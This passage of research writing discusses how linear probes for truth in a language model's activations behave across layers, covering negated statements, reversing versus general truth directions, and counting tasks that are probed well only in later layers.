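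In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 both accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. The failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported may therefore depend partly on which layer a probe reads.

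When the model had to do arithmetic or count how many cities in a list were in a given country, probes for truth worked well only in much later layers. An exception was a list of two cities, where the model can check each one separately instead of counting. This order is consistent with the account of factual recall in which lower layers gather attributes and higher layers combine them. It doesn't suggest that a model first determines whether a statement is true and then uses that to retrieve the facts.

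Poulis and colleagues studied finished models, so their results can't show whether compression pressure affects this order. As with other intermediate facts, the prediction loss doesn't reward encoding truth earlier than the layers that use it. An experiment that varied the pressure would also need negated statements, to distinguish a general truth direction from the simpler association between a city and its country.
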